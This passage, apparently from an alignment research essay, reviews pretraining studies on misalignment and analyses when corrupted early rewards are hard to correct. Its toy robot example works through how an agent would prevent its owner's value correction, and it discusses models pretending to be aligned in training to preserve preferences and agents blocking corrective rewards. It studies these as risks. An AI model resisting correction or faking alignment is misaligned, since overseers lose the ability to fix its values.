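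There is evidence that pretraining has lasting effects. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites two studies in which behaviour learned during pretraining was harder to remove than behaviour learned afterwards. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that when the share of misaligned examples in a synthetic pretraining set was raised from 32.5 to 100 percent, later training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour led to more misalignment in other areas. That misalignment rose from about 7 to 15 percent on the hardest task but hardly changed on the easiest.

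The strongest evidence on timing comes from Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and asked them to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of scenarios. An ordinary model chose the misaligned action 45 percent of the time. Adding synthetic stories and articles about well-behaved AI systems, about 1 percent of the training text, cut this to 9 percent. After both models received the same further training and a prompt to be helpful, harmless and honest, the rates were 34 percent for the ordinary model and 9 percent for the one trained with the synthetic text.

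So a good early lesson lasted, but it didn't have to come early. When the researchers added the documents throughout pretraining, the final model chose the misaligned action 13.2 percent of the time. When they added them only in the last 1 percent, with about a tenth as much synthetic text, the figure was 15.2 percent. (These two figures are for models without the prompt.)

Adding documents about misaligned AI systems to pretraining raised the misalignment rate from 45 to 51 percent, but after further training this model was less misaligned than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that seeing bad behaviour early may make it easier for later training to target. However, some models that saw such documents only late in pretraining stayed more misaligned. The small differences may not mean much, because each condition had only one training run and the models only had to choose between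 two written options, which is much simpler than acting in the world.

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, varied the timing more directly. They added refusals and explanations of why some content is harmful, starting at the beginning of pretraining or after 20 or 60 percent of it. Under ordinary use, the models that started after 20 or 60 percent were generally the safest before any further training. With a method that steers the model away from text it recognises as harmful, starting at the beginning worked best. Starting earlier also meant more safety data in total, so the study doesn't separate the effects of timing and amount.

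These studies make it likely that early training matters, but they don't show a sensitive period after which values are fixed. The last part of pretraining can matter a lot too. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) found that when a model was later trained to refuse harmful requests, changing only this part of pretraining affected how much of that refusal training survived ordinary further training.

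Unlike parents, developers can also save copies of a model during training and return to one made before the corruption began. This removes the error completely, but they have to know when the corruption started, and they lose whatever the model learned afterwards.

### Stable values and correctable values

Potapov and Rodionov recognise a central conflict in their proposal. An agent's values can't stay fixed, because its picture of the world is never complete. But changing them requires either more external rewards, which they call unsafe, or a very difficult manual update. Their hierarchy of values lets the agent add new values, but it doesn't repair an error in the values at the bottom of the hierarchy.

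A capable agent may also resist correction. Suppose the robot in the opening example has a w of 0.9 and received an early false report of 1 about the shower, then a later accurate report of 0. It now values the shower at 0.9. If its owner offers to correct this value, the robot predicts that it would then spend its time in the kitchen, which it values at 0.8. By its present values, it would lose 0.1 per step, or 100 over 1,000 steps. It will therefore prevent the correction if doing so loses it less than 100, even though the correction would increase true utility by 800.

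If w were 1, the robot would accept a loss of up to 200 to keep its values. So giving more weight to early experience makes an agent harder to persuade and gives it a stronger reason to stop people from trying.

This argument assumes that the robot can foresee the correction and that it treats its stored value as a goal. A CR agent would instead treat 0.9 as an estimate of the true reward and accept information that the estimate was wrong. Language models may be able to foresee a correction. Tice and colleagues discuss how a model might notice it is in training and pretend to be aligned to preserve its preferences. They suggest that giving it values close to the intended ones before reinforcement learning could make it less likely to acquire a wrong goal to protect. They didn't test this, but it is a good reason to correct errors early, before the agent can resist.

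Designers have reason to keep an agent correctable after its early training, because they can't be sure that training went right. But any channel that can correct the agent's values can also corrupt them. If early reports are false 5 percent of the time and late ones 20 percent, and the kitchen is worth 0.4, a robot that relies mainly on the early report ends up in the shower 5 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for one that relies mainly on the late report. Correctability is therefore an advantage only if the later channel is more reliable, which it probably isn't if the agent can influence it.

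One compromise is to allow corrections only when several people agree. Suppose three supervisors each misjudge whether the robot needs correcting 10 percent of the time, and the robot changes its values only if all three say it should. If their errors are independent, the robot changes its values 73 percent of the time when it needs correcting and 0.1 percent of the time when it doesn't. But if half of each supervisor's errors have a shared cause, the rate of unnecessary changes rises to about 5 percent.

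Designers can combine this with a protected record of early rewards. If they later discover that the lens was greasy during the first week, they can discount that week's readings and have the agent relearn its values. The agent then has to trust a claim about the old rewards, but not a new stream of rewards. Someone could still falsify that claim or edit the record, but an archive is easier to guard than a sensor the robot uses every day. This seems a better design than storing only the values, although none of these experiments tested it on corrupted rewards.

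### An experiment that would settle the point

None of these studies shows whether the same corrupt rewards do more lasting harm early in an agent's training than late. To find out, researchers could train an agent on accurate rewards and save copies after 10, 50 and 90 percent of its training. They would give each copy the same 1,000 corrupted rewards, then accurate rewards until it performed as well as an otherwise identical copy that had received no corrupted ones. The number of accurate rewards required would measure how hard the error was to correct. Since every copy would get the same corruption and the same opportunity to recover, differences would reflect how far training had progressed before the corruption rather than the amount of data.

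The tests would have to include situations that resemble those where the reward was corrupted, because Dubiński and colleagues' models looked safe without such cues. Researchers would also need many more runs per condition than the four or five that Jose and Stastny had, since results can vary widely between runs.

Researchers could then repeat the experiment with three groups of agents. Agents in the first group would store their early values as Potapov and Rodionov propose. Those in the second would keep a record of their early rewards and have part of their network reset. Those in the third would be able to block the accurate rewards for a small penalty, and to predict how those rewards would affect them.

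If young copies needed no more correction than old ones, developers would have little reason to treat early reward as special and could concentrate on the quality of later feedback. If young copies needed much more, and resetting the network didn't help, accurate early rewards would be essential. Frequent blocking in the third group would be most worrying, because it would mean even a reliable source of correction may come too late.
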